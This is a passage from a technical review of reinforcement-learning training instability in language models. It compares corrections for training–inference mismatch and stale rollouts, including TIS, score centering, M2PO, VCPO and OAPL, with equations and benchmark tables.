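Yu and colleagues measured the disagreements in a trained mixture-of-experts model and calculated that using the exact c_t, with no cap, made their upper bound on gradient noise more than twenty times as large as using no correction. In experiments on GSM8K with a half-billion-parameter model, Yao and colleagues compared TIS with recomputation alone, bypass and uncapped importance weights, and only TIS worked consistently. They also used TIS with 8-bit rollouts, which are faster to generate but widen the mismatch. On the 32-billion-parameter model, these runs matched BF16 rollouts with TIS and did better than BF16 rollouts without it. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a small mismatch, TIS sometimes made no difference but did no harm.

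TIS did less well in Qi and colleagues' longer test, where it only postponed the collapse and accuracy peaked at 82 percent in one library and 88 percent in the other. One likely reason is the bias of token-level weights, which grows with response length.

*Sequence rejection* deals with whole responses. It adds up the disagreement over all the tokens of a response and drops the response if the total exceeds a threshold τ_seq:

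$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RS}}=\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}K(q_t)\le\tau_{\text{seq}}\Big]\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}\big(r^{\text{byp}}_t,A_t\big).$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. K is the KL estimator, either k1 or k3, and q_t is the ratio chosen to measure disagreement. With k3, a 1,000-token response whose ratio is 1.01 at every token has a total of about 0.05.

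Liu and colleagues proposed a related rule, *masked importance sampling*, which multiplies the ratios c_t over the whole response. If the product is above a limit, the rule discards the response; otherwise, it uses the product as the response's weight. This was the stable but slow BF16 method in the tests by Qi and colleagues, who attribute its slowness to the high variance of whole-response weights. Plain rejection avoids that source of noise because it uses the product only to decide whether to keep a response, but the model still can't learn from the rejected responses.

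The researchers used VeXact as a reference to test how closely each correction reproduces training without mismatch. They compared four versions on Qwen3-1.7B, using a token cap of 2 and a sequence threshold of 0.001, both taken from earlier work. Rejection based on c_t earned more reward than rejection based on r^byp. A likely reason is that r^byp also grows when the policy learns, so a filter based on it removes responses because of progress as well as mismatch, even though PPO's clipping already limits how far the policy moves.

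The combination of TIS with rejection based on c_t tracked the VeXact run most closely, and using k1 or k3 for the total made little difference. The two parts complement each other because a single token with a huge ratio can distort an update even if the rest of its response is fine, while a long response can drift far from the training engine's policy without any one token standing out. The result also limits the practical importance of the deployment gap, since in this setting a corrected run came close to one in which the engines agreed completely, even though corrections do not make them agree. None of the four versions used TIS alone, so the comparison does not show how much the rejection step added.

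The thresholds are harder to transfer than the method. Without an exact run for comparison, a developer can see that a setting gives a high reward but can't tell how much useful data it discards or how far the run still is from training without mismatch.

VeXact also remained stable in GRPO runs with two more random seeds, with a second mathematics dataset and with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The evidence at larger scale is weaker, because the result for the 30-billion-parameter model comes from a single seed and the comparison of corrections used only the 1.7-billion-parameter model. All of the training used mathematics problems with checkable answers, not the long tool-use episodes in which Liu and colleagues had seen their runs crash.

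## Fixes that leave the numerical disagreement in place

The VeXact comparison shows that making the two engines agree can save a training run, but not that this is the only way to save one. Exact agreement slows generation and needs matching kernels for every type of model. LMSYS reports that when training uses BF16 and generation uses 8-bit numbers, the gap between the engines widens as mixture-of-experts models get larger. Three research groups instead attribute the failure to the size of the updates, a small bias that builds up with every step, or distorted token weights that change what the optimizer maximizes.

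### Learning-rate decay triggered by response length

*Beyond Precision*, published in February 2026, starts from a failed run that trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems. Each batch held 64 problems with 16 responses each, and the trainer made one update per batch at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Around step 300, validation accuracy collapsed and the gap between the engines began to grow. The researchers tried several importance-weight corrections, but only token-level truncated importance sampling (TIS) prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it and then failed more completely than the uncorrected run.

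The gradient norm also rose during the run. As a model fits its training problems, the useful part of the gradient should shrink, so the researchers took the rise as a sign of growing noise. A standard inequality shows why smaller steps might help. If g is the true gradient, b the bias of the estimated gradient, V its variance, η the learning rate and L a limit on how fast the true gradient can change, then

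$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{k+1})]-J(\theta_k)\;\ge\;\eta\Big(1-\tfrac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|g\|^2+\eta(1-L\eta)\langle g,b\rangle-\tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(V+\|b\|^2\big).$$

When η is small, halving it roughly halves both the progress term and the bias term, and quarters the noise penalty. A bias that points against the true gradient therefore does as much harm per unit of progress at a low learning rate as at a high one.

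Zhang, Li and colleagues report in their post on the experiments that cutting the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ alone suppressed the mismatch for close to 3,000 steps. *Beyond Precision* suggests that training can move the weights into regions where small rounding errors have large effects, but leaves the question open.

Harm that accumulates in proportion to the learning rate could also explain the result. The original run collapsed after 300 steps at 10⁻⁶, and 3,000 steps at 10⁻⁷ add up to the same total learning rate, so such harm would take about 3,000 steps to appear at the lower rate. However, the slower run had a sudden surge at around 1,500 steps, so it did not simply repeat the original run at a tenth of the speed.

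Training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ from the start wastes the early phase, when larger updates are safe, so the trainer needs a signal for when to lower the rate. The number of passes through the data is a poor signal. A run on a quarter of the problems collapsed slightly later than the run on all of them, and a run on 2.5 percent of them still improved for 300 steps. Response length worked better. The average response jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. Since the bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length, a threefold increase in length raises the bound ninefold. The damage takes time to build up, so the jump comes well before the collapse.

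The schedule sets its decay period to about 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurs. It halves the learning rate once per period until the rate reaches a tenth of its initial value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the jump came near step 110 and the best period was 204 steps, so the rate halved at steps 204, 408 and 612 and reached its minimum at step 816. A period of 125 also kept the run stable, while 250 only delayed the collapse. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the jump came at step 90, and a period of 160 did better than 100 or 204. The factor of 1.8 is based on results from these same two models, so these runs are not an independent test of it.

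The schedule also stabilized a run with masked importance sampling, which had collapsed without it, and a run in FP16. In *Beyond Precision*, FP16 without the schedule collapsed much as BF16 did, which conflicts with the stable FP16 training that Qi and colleagues reported. Qi and colleagues trained only on problems their model could solve, so finer rounding may prevent collapse on an easy training set but not on a broader one.

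The schedule did not stabilize training when the mismatch was larger. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 8-bit (FP8) rollouts, halving the learning rate every 234 steps for Qwen3-4B and every 249 steps for Qwen3-1.7B. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were slightly higher than with plain GRPO, at 65.7 against 64.4 percent for the larger model and 52.2 against 50.9 percent for the smaller, but both runs were still unstable and degraded as training continued. A control run that discarded about two thirds of its updates at random also collapsed, so changing the weights less often is not enough either. Each model was tested with only one decay period, so these results do not rule out that a faster decay would work.

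### Score centering

Reinforcement learning can fail because of rounding, even though supervised fine-tuning is stable on text from an entirely different model. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) investigated why in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They created a mismatch by slightly perturbing the weights of the copy that generated the responses.

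When that copy stayed fixed throughout training, only rewards of 1 and 0 gave a stable run. When the trainer updated the copy's weights after every step, those same rewards gave the least stable run, and group-centered rewards, some of them negative, gave the most stable. Learning from positive examples therefore becomes dangerous when their source follows the model being trained.

The explanation comes from looking at one position in a response. Let p_v and q_v be the probabilities that the training engine and the inference engine give token v there, and let s_v = ∇_θ log p_v be the token's score. Averaged under p, the score is zero. The inference engine samples from q, however, so the average that training actually sees is

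$$\bar s=\sum_v q_v s_v=\sum_v (q_v-p_v)\,s_v,$$

which is zero if the engines agree and generally not otherwise. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the expected update at this position is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s_y]=D+S,\qquad D=\bar s\,\mathbb{E}_q[R],\qquad S=\text{Cov}_q(R,s_y),$$

where y is the sampled token, R the reward of the finished response, D the *drift* and S the signal. Only the signal depends on which tokens led to which rewards. The drift depends on the average reward alone, and when that is positive it pulls the training engine's probabilities towards those of the inference engine.

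For the logit of a single token, s̄ is q − p. Suppose the training engine gives a token a probability p of 0.60, the inference engine gives it a probability q of 0.62, and the average reward is 0.5. The drift pushes the token's logit up by 0.01 times the learning rate, whether or not the token improves the reward. If q stayed at 0.62, the push would stop once p reached 0.62. But the inference engine loads the new weights after the update. If its error still favours the same token, q rises above 0.62 and stays above p.

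Group-centered rewards reduce the drift but don't remove it. The advantages of all responses to a prompt sum to zero, but the average advantage after a given prefix usually isn't zero. When the average is positive, as it is if the solution is on track, the drift moves the training engine's probabilities closer to the inference engine's. After a mistake the average is negative, and the drift moves them further apart.

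*Score centering* subtracts the average score from the sampled token's score:

$$\tilde s_y=s_y-\bar s,\qquad \mathbb{E}_q[R\,\tilde s_y]=\text{Cov}_q(R,s_y).$$

The expected update then contains only the signal. It still differs from the exact on-policy update, because the covariance is an average over the inference engine's choices instead of the training engine's. In code, the correction is one extra term in the loss,

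$$\mathcal{L}=-R\Big(\log p_y-\sum_v \text{sg}[q_v]\,\log p_v\Big),$$

where sg tells the optimizer to treat q_v as a constant.

Full importance weights also cancel the drift, but capping extreme weights brings some of it back. The centering term depends only on the prefix and needs no cap. Subtracting an exact prediction of the reward at every prefix would cancel the drift too. PPO's value network approximates this prediction, which may be one reason PPO has been more stable than GRPO in multi-turn tool use.

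The exact sum requires the inference engine's probability for every token in the vocabulary. With 152,000 tokens, storing these probabilities takes 608 kilobytes per position, or about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin therefore stored only the 128 most probable tokens and filled in the rest with the training engine's probabilities, rescaled so that the total was 1. In their tests, this matched the exact version, and run times were within 1 percent of those of the baseline methods.

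The first test of score centering used Qwen3-0.6B with random noise added to the weights of the sampling copy. Training with TIS was stable at the lowest of three noise levels but collapsed around step 180 at the middle level and step 40 at the highest. At the highest level, only score centering, alone or combined with another correction, remained stable. The earlier collapse at higher noise is consistent with an accumulating error. With an 8-bit integer sampler, score centering again did best. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best in combination with TIS or masking. Training with PPO's clipping remained stable under this lag but collapsed under both noise and quantization.

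The largest tests trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems for 800 steps. The training engine stayed in BF16 while the inference engine used progressively coarser numbers, including in its cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens:

| Inference engine | No correction | TIS | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | Stable, 58% | Similar to no correction | Similar to no correction |
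| Same, with a 4-bit floating-point cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers with a 4-bit integer cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

Score centering clearly beat TIS only at the most extreme setting. The percentages are training accuracy, measured on the quantized engine's own responses, so they do not show how well the same weights would perform at higher precision. Responses were also short, with sequence limits of 512 tokens for the smallest model and 1,024 for the largest. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately exaggerated the mismatch because the best methods were indistinguishable under mild mismatch in the runs that were feasible for them. They assume that severe mismatch over a short run can stand in for mild mismatch over a long one, but their experiments do not test this.

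### The regularized version

Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, examined in November what the method leaves uncorrected. Whether a token was a good choice depends on what the model writes next, and in the training data the behavior policy μ wrote the continuation. If the current policy has moved far from μ, it might continue differently and the same token could have a different value. Their version adds a penalty on the distance between the two policies at each token:

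$$\hat g=A\big(w_y s_y-\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,s]\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho\log\rho\;s].$$

Here A is the response's advantage, ρ is the token's importance weight, and w is either 1 or the capped weight. The last term, the gradient of a KL penalty with strength β, grows quickly when the policy assigns high probability to tokens that were unlikely under μ. Bai and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the number of times the sampler must load new model weights need not grow with response length. The proof sets β to 2, but their experiments use 0.01 or 0.001.

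They also replaced the list of 128 most probable tokens with random draws from μ, which give an unbiased estimate of the average score. Every version with random draws scored higher than the version with the list, both on Countdown and in mathematics runs with Qwen3-32B. These results conflict with Marek and Ryabinin's finding that the list was good enough, though the mathematics comparison used one seed per method.

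The penalty changed the final accuracy of a dense 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics by less than one percentage point. It had a much larger effect in tasks where one action changes which actions are available later. In Crafter, a survival game, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.1 with score centering, 3.3 with TIS added, and 14.2 with both TIS and the penalty added. In these runs, the sampler loaded new weights only every 64 updates.

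The software-engineering runs trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on 2,394 programming tasks while generation continued in parallel. Bai and colleagues then tested the models on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with eight attempts at each. Every score comes from a single training run:

| Method | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped token importance weights | 57.1% | 0.4% |
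| TIS | 52.3% | 51.5% |
| Score centering | 58.5% | 21.1% |
| Score centering with TIS | 59.1% | 36.0% |
| Regularized score centering | 61.1% | 47.9% |
| Regularized score centering with TIS | 54.8% | 54.5% |

At the lower learning rate, all six methods scored within nine points of one another, and with one seed each, their order means little. The differences were larger when the rate was doubled: plain score centering lost 37 points, and adding the penalty recovered most of that loss. TIS alone lost less than one point, and adding score centering to it worsened its result at the higher rate. The best regularized version beat plain TIS by only three points at that rate.

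These runs used BF16 for both training and generation, so they are better evidence about policy lag than about coarse arithmetic. They also support part of the argument in *Beyond Precision*. For score centering with TIS, the average difference in log-probability between the two policies was about twice as large at the higher learning rate, even though the policies were a similar number of updates apart.

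### Distorted token weights as a changed objective

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, asked why the gap between the engines grows during training at all, since the software stays the same. Their answer is that the mismatch changes what the optimizer maximizes. With c_t as the training engine's old probability for a token divided by the inference engine's, the effective objective is approximately

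$$J'(\theta)= J(\theta)+\Delta J(\theta),\qquad \Delta J(\theta)\simeq\sum_{i,t}\text{Cov}_{\text{train}}\big(X_{i,t},\,1/c_{i,t}\big),$$

where X_{i,t} is the contribution of token t in response i to the ordinary GRPO objective. The extra term appears because sampling from the inference engine amounts to giving each token a weight of 1/c_t, and these weights average 1. It is positive when tokens that the inference engine overrates tend to have positive advantages. An update can therefore raise the objective by favouring such tokens, which widens the gap and does nothing for the reward. Dong and colleagues call this *objective-level hacking*, by analogy with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed scorer.

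Rare tokens complete a feedback loop. The engines' probabilities differ most for these tokens, and the inference engine is more likely to sample the ones to which it assigns too high a probability. As the gap between the engines grows, the weights of these tokens become more distorted, which widens the gap further. This would explain why restarting from an earlier checkpoint or changing the data often fails to prevent a collapse.

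The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, with four updates per batch of 128 problems and 16 responses per problem. Adding TIS slowed the growth of the gap and improved validation accuracy. TIS does not change the engines' arithmetic, so the biased update must have caused part of the growth. Tighter token-level clipping, which also changes token weights, made the gap grow faster. Clipping whole responses did not produce this growth, even though it initially clipped about 15 percent of the data, compared with about 0.2 percent for token-level clipping.

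Dong and colleagues then distorted the token weights in the stable setup with whole-response clipping. When they multiplied the weights of all tokens with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3, the gap grew in every case, and faster with larger factors. It also grew when they set these weights to zero. A systematic increase of 20 percent was therefore enough to widen the gap, but random changes of similar size did not make it grow abnormally when they multiplied each token's weight by an independent random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

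This is good evidence that bias can cause the growth. It is weaker evidence that variance is harmless, because independent changes to so many tokens largely cancel within a batch and so may add little noise to the gradient. The runs also cover only one mixture-of-experts model, and Dong and colleagues say that other mechanisms may contribute to collapse.

### Which experiments separate the accounts

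In *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, replacing vLLM with VeXact was enough to keep the runs improving. This is evidence against the view that noisy optimization is the root cause and mismatch only a symptom, because runs with identical engines should then eventually fail too. Optimization may still determine how fast the mismatch grows. The lower learning rate in *Beyond Precision* supports this weaker claim, but the failure under FP8 rollouts shows that slowing the growth does not always prevent a collapse.

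Score centering and TIS both kept the 30-billion-parameter model stable with a 4-bit cache, so a run can be stable even while the engines disagree. Neither method recovered the 58 percent accuracy of the 8-bit run, although some of that loss may come from the lower-precision engine producing less accurate answers.

The VeXact runs cannot separate drift from objective-level hacking, because both disappear when the engines agree. The two are also closely related mathematically. At a single position and at the start of an update, the gradient of Dong and colleagues' extra term is

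$$\nabla\Delta J=\mathbb{E}_q[A\,s]-\mathbb{E}_p[A\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[A]\,\bar s+\big(\text{Cov}_q(A,s)-\text{Cov}_p(A,s)\big).$$

Score centering removes the first part, the drift, but leaves the difference between the covariances. If drift is the whole problem, score centering alone should be enough. It was enough under quantization with short responses, but not when the policies had moved further apart, as in Crafter. Drift therefore looks like the main danger from low-precision arithmetic, while old samples introduce errors that centering cannot correct.

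If drift is the cause, adding a constant to every reward should change how stable a run is, and the Countdown comparison of reward schemes supports this. If objective-level hacking is the cause, distorting the token weights without changing the engines should make the gap grow, as it did in the runs with injected weights. That second result does not rule out drift, because unequal weights also make the average score nonzero. Repeating the injected-weight runs with score centering would show which part of the bias matters. If the gap stopped growing, the cause would be drift, and if it kept growing, the cause would be the covariance that centering does not remove.

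## Learning from samples hundreds of updates old

Two engines that round differently can produce different results even with the same weights. A rollout that is 256 updates old was generated with earlier weights, so its gap from the current model also includes everything the model has learned since. Developers still want to use such rollouts because episodes with tools are slow to generate. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of software-engineering runs that take more than 100 minutes.

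### Why unclipped training rises and then collapses

Zheng and colleagues held each rollout in a buffer for a fixed number of updates and then trained on it once. Their trainer makes four updates per batch, so a nominal lag of 256 updates is actually 256 to 259, and even the fresh-data baseline has a lag of 0 to 3. During the first 256 updates, no earlier policy is old enough to supply the rollouts, so the model trains on the base model's responses, with new problems each time.

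In ordinary GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B at lags of 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256 updates, accuracy rose more slowly and ended lower as the lag increased. A run without clipping at lag 256 tested whether this was because old responses teach the model less. It learned faster than the clipped run and at times matched training on fresh data, but eventually collapsed.

The unclipped run's early success shows that clipping caused much of GRPO's slow learning. Zheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that stale data is as informative as fresh data, but the run supports this only until training fails.

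GRPO clipped few tokens even at high lag, averaging 1.22 percent for Qwen2.5-32B at lag 256, compared with 0.05 percent at lag 0. But the clipped tokens matter more than most. Frequently clipped words include "First", "Thus" and "verify", which open or redirect a step of reasoning. In a sample of 90 million training tokens, average entropy was higher where the importance ratio was further from 1. The model has several plausible continuations at such points, so training can change their probabilities a lot. Without a limit, large ratios also make the gradient noisy, and Zheng and colleagues blame this noise for the collapse.

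### M2PO's limit on the batch average

Their method, M2PO (Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization), tries to remove only the most extreme ratios. It measures the gap between the two policies by the second moment of the log-ratio,

$$\hat M_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log r_i)^2,$$

where r_i is the importance ratio of token i. The k1 estimator averages −log r, so ratios of 2 and 0.5 cancel to zero. Their second moment is 0.48. If every ratio lies between 1/R and R, then

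$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[(r-1)^2]\le R^2 M_2,$$

so a limit on M₂ also limits the variance of the weights.

M2PO applies its limit only to tokens that PPO could clip, which are those with a positive advantage and an importance ratio r above 1, or a negative advantage and r below 1. If the average of (log r)² over these tokens exceeds 0.04, the method drops the token with the largest value and repeats until the average is within the limit. Dropped tokens contribute no gradient, and the others keep their full importance weight.

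A value of 0.04 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 0.82 or 1.22, close to PPO's usual limits, but M2PO applies it to the batch average instead of to each token. Suppose 1,000 tokens have a positive advantage, 900 with a ratio of 1.05 and 100 with a ratio of 1.3. PPO would drop the 100 tokens with the higher ratio, while M2PO keeps them because the average squared log-ratio is only 0.009. If one of those 100 tokens had a ratio of 20, the average would still be only 0.018, and that token would stay in the update with twenty times the usual weight. M2PO therefore restrains batches with many large ratios but does not cap individual ratios.

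The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | GRPO, lag 0 | GRPO, lag 256 | M2PO, lag 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

The threshold was 0.04 for all six models. On the 32B model, M2PO dropped only 0.06 percent of tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems also performed about as well with M2PO at lag 256 as with GRPO on fresh data.

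Each mathematics score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight benchmarks, so the scores would not reveal a decline late in training. The reward curve for the 32B model is better evidence of stability because it stayed close to the fresh-data curve over about 4,000 updates. On the 1.7B model, the lead over fresh-data GRPO does not show that old data are better, because the two runs also clip differently.

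Huang and colleagues got a very different result with M2PO in their own asynchronous system. They trained Qwen2-1.5B on GSM8K with a maximum lag of 12 and the recommended threshold. The share of tokens M2PO kept became erratic and at times fell almost to zero, while the KL divergence spiked and validation accuracy dropped. Reducing the lag to 10 did not reliably help. They suspect the cause is that their system mixes rollouts of different ages and loads new weights in the middle of responses. They also deliberately chose GPUs on which the numerical mismatch between the training and inference engines is larger than usual, which may have contributed.

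### VCPO's smaller steps for unreliable batches

Huang and colleagues had found that the effective sample size fell before their runs collapsed. Their method, VCPO (Variance Controlled Policy Optimization), uses this measurement to set the learning rate:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\text{ESS}}{B}.$$

B is the number of responses in the batch, ρ_off is the effective sample size of the current batch as a fraction of B, and ρ_on is the same fraction for an on-policy step at the start. VCPO treats a batch with a low effective sample size as a small batch. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for the Adam optimizer, which halves the learning rate when the batch size is divided by four. If the fraction falls from 0.55 to 0.055, the learning rate falls to about 32 percent of its normal value.

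VCPO gives each whole response a single weight, capped at 8. It computes the effective sample size from the uncapped weights, because capping would hide the imbalance that the effective sample size is meant to reveal.

The second part of VCPO is a baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient. With w_i as the weight of response i, g_i its score and R_i its reward, the estimate is the average of w_i(R_i − b)g_i. A constant b does not change the expected value when the weights are exact, so one can choose it to minimize the average of w_i²(R_i − b)²‖g_i‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

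$$b^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\|g_i\|^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\|g_i\|^2}.$$

A response with a large weight and a large gradient moves the minimum-variance baseline towards its own reward, which shrinks its advantage. For example, four responses might have equal gradient norms, weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1, and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. With the mean reward of 0.25 as the baseline, the update multiplies the first response's gradient by 5 × (1 − 0.25) = 3.75. The minimum-variance baseline is 25/28, or about 0.89, which reduces this factor to 0.54. Calculating it requires the gradient norm of every response. Huang and colleagues compute these norms in the same backward pass as the update, which lengthens each step by 19 percent.

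In the GSM8K setup with lag 12, most other methods failed, and FP16 only delayed the collapse. VCPO remained stable and matched training on fresh data. It also stayed stable with Qwen2.5-7B at lags of up to 128. A fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁷ also made training with capped weights more stable, but learning was slower and accuracy was lower. VCPO instead takes full-size steps whenever the batch is reliable.

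The tool-use run trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems over up to five turns, with 2,048 responses per batch and up to 12,288 tokens per response. Huang and colleagues limited the lag to 2 because long episodes with tools are more fragile. The run collapsed with capped weights alone, but with VCPO it reached 27.8 percent on AIME 2025 after 220 steps. Synchronous training reached 26.7 percent after 300 steps. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about a third of one problem.

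VCPO took about 42 hours and the synchronous run about 105, so VCPO was 2.5 times as fast. Each VCPO step was about 1.8 times as fast because generation and training overlapped, and the rest of the gain came from needing fewer steps. The smaller number of steps may not carry over to other runs.

### OAPL's regression without importance weights

M2PO and VCPO both keep the policy gradient and control its importance weights. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, replace the gradient with a regression. Their method, OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy), starts from a goal that rewards good responses and penalizes distance from the behavior policy μ:

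$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\mu].$$

The exact solution multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, π*(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)e^{R(x,y)/β}. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=R(x,y)-V^*(x),\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

OAPL estimates V* from a group of responses to the same prompt. It then replaces π* with the current policy π_θ in the first equation and minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. OAPL needs no importance weights because the equation holds for each response separately. The exact solution therefore minimizes the loss whichever policy generated the samples, provided the samples cover the possible responses.

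The ratio of the two policies still appears, but inside a logarithm. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each, the importance weight was 21,000, but its logarithm is about 10. With β set to 0.01, the response contributes only 0.1 to the left-hand side.

For a prompt on which half the responses are correct, β = 1 gives V* = 0.62. The regression target then makes correct responses 1.46 times as likely and wrong ones 0.54 times as likely, and the updates stop once the policy reaches those probabilities. Ritter and colleagues instead use two separate constants. They tried values of 1 and 5 for estimating V*, and 0.01 and 0.001 in the loss. With 1 and 0.01, the target for a correct response becomes e³⁸ times its old probability, which is impossible if half of all responses are already correct. The penalty is therefore much weaker in practice than in the derivation, and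 the exact solution above no longer minimizes the loss.

Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on mathematics, giving the inference engine new weights only every 50 updates. After each transfer, they discarded all older responses. Over three runs, OAPL scored higher on three competition benchmarks than GRPO with importance weights and a lag of at most one update. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. OAPL also learned stably with an interval of 100 updates.

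The claim of learning at lags above 400 updates comes from a programming experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model. The starting model wrote eight responses to each problem, and the trainer made about 400 updates on them without generating new ones. The resulting model then answered 4,000 of the problems again and trained on those responses for four passes. On 279 test problems, the best of the four final checkpoints matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting model with a variant of GRPO. The experiment used about 200,000 training responses, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder.

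In OAPL's programming experiment, the lag reached about 400 only at the end of a round, and there were two rounds. M2PO kept its lag at 256 or more throughout training. The OAPL experiment shows that a model can learn a great deal from a few large, fixed sets of responses, but it does not show that OAPL would stay stable over thousands of updates at a lag of about 400.

### Why low-reward samples are riskier

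Old samples are more dangerous when they tell the model what to avoid. If we treat each whole response as a single action with its own logit, the expected update without importance weights changes the logit of response a in proportion to

$$\mu(a)A(a)-\pi_\theta(a)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[A].$$

If every advantage is positive, the push on a reaches zero when π_θ(a) equals μ(a)A(a)/𝔼_μ[A], so training has a definite stopping point. If a has a negative advantage, the term μ(a)A(a) is negative and stays the same size however unlikely a becomes under π_θ. In on-policy training, μ equals π_θ, so the push fades as the model stops producing a. When a is a stored sample, the push continues long after the model would have stopped producing it. In a real network, all responses share the same weights, so these needless pushes also disturb good responses.

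Le Roux and colleagues proposed tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) in 2025 to deal with this asymmetry. It gives responses with positive rewards a weight of 1 and responses with negative rewards their importance weight, capped at 1. The update against a bad response then shrinks as its probability under the current policy falls, as it would on-policy. Good responses don't get an importance weight because it would be smallest for those the current policy rarely produces, which are the most useful to learn from.

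Asymmetric REINFORCE, which Arnal and colleagues introduced the same year, changes the baseline instead. Lowering the baseline gives more responses a positive advantage and shrinks the remaining negative advantages. Arnal and colleagues proved that the policy improves if the baseline is below the behavior policy's average reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, which is at the limit of this condition.

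In the earlier example, three actions had rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 and behavior probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a baseline of 0.46, the average reward, led to the second-best action. A baseline of 0 instead leads to a policy that picks the second-best action 78 percent of the time and the best one 22 percent, for an average reward of 0.92. If each new policy supplies the samples for the next round, the best action overtakes the second-best after 14 rounds in total. A baseline of 0.4 satisfies the condition for improvement, which guarantees a higher average reward but not that the policy keeps the best action. With this baseline, the worst action has a negative advantage, and the second-best again ends up with all the probability.

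This would explain why training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0 when Marek and Ryabinin kept the sampling copy fixed. But protection against bad samples may not be enough at very high lag. Zheng and colleagues tested TOPR and three other methods at lag 256 on the Llama model, and most broke down early.

OAPL takes the opposite approach with its baseline, V*, which is always at least as high as the average reward (0.62 against 0.5 in the example above). Wrong responses therefore start with a larger negative advantage than under GRPO. The regression target sets a finite limit on how far their probability should fall, which stops the updates from pushing it down indefinitely.

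### When older samples hurt and when they help

A stress test from July 2026 suggests that ordinary corrections do not remove the harm from old samples. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 1,600 updates, making 4, 8 or 16 updates on each batch of rollouts. The batch grew in proportion to the number of updates made on it, so each response was apparently used once and the last ones were up to 15 updates old, although the paper describes this setup as reusing rollouts.

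They also tested their own correction, selective importance sampling (SIS), which randomly accepts or rejects each token. The probability of acceptance is the token's ratio divided by the largest ratio among the old policy's most probable tokens. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ratio as their weight.

Li and colleagues argue that this adds no bias because the accepted tokens follow the current policy. That would be true if the update used only the accepted tokens, but it also uses the rejected ones. If the old policy gives two tokens equal probability and the current policy gives them 75% and 25%, the combined weights produce a split of 60% to 40%. SIS therefore corrects for only part of the difference between the policies, in exchange for less noise.

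The scores are percentages averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit, and GSPO clips based on the average ratio across a whole response.

| Method | 4 updates | 8 updates | 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.05 | 49.14 | 48.58 |
| GRPO with SIS | 52.59 | 51.64 | 51.92 |
| DAPO | 51.24 | 51.54 | 48.81 |
| DAPO with SIS | 55.14 | 53.41 | 52.92 |
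| GSPO | 52.44 | 50.12 | 49.03 |
| GSPO with SIS | 53.54 | 52.22 | 50.19 |

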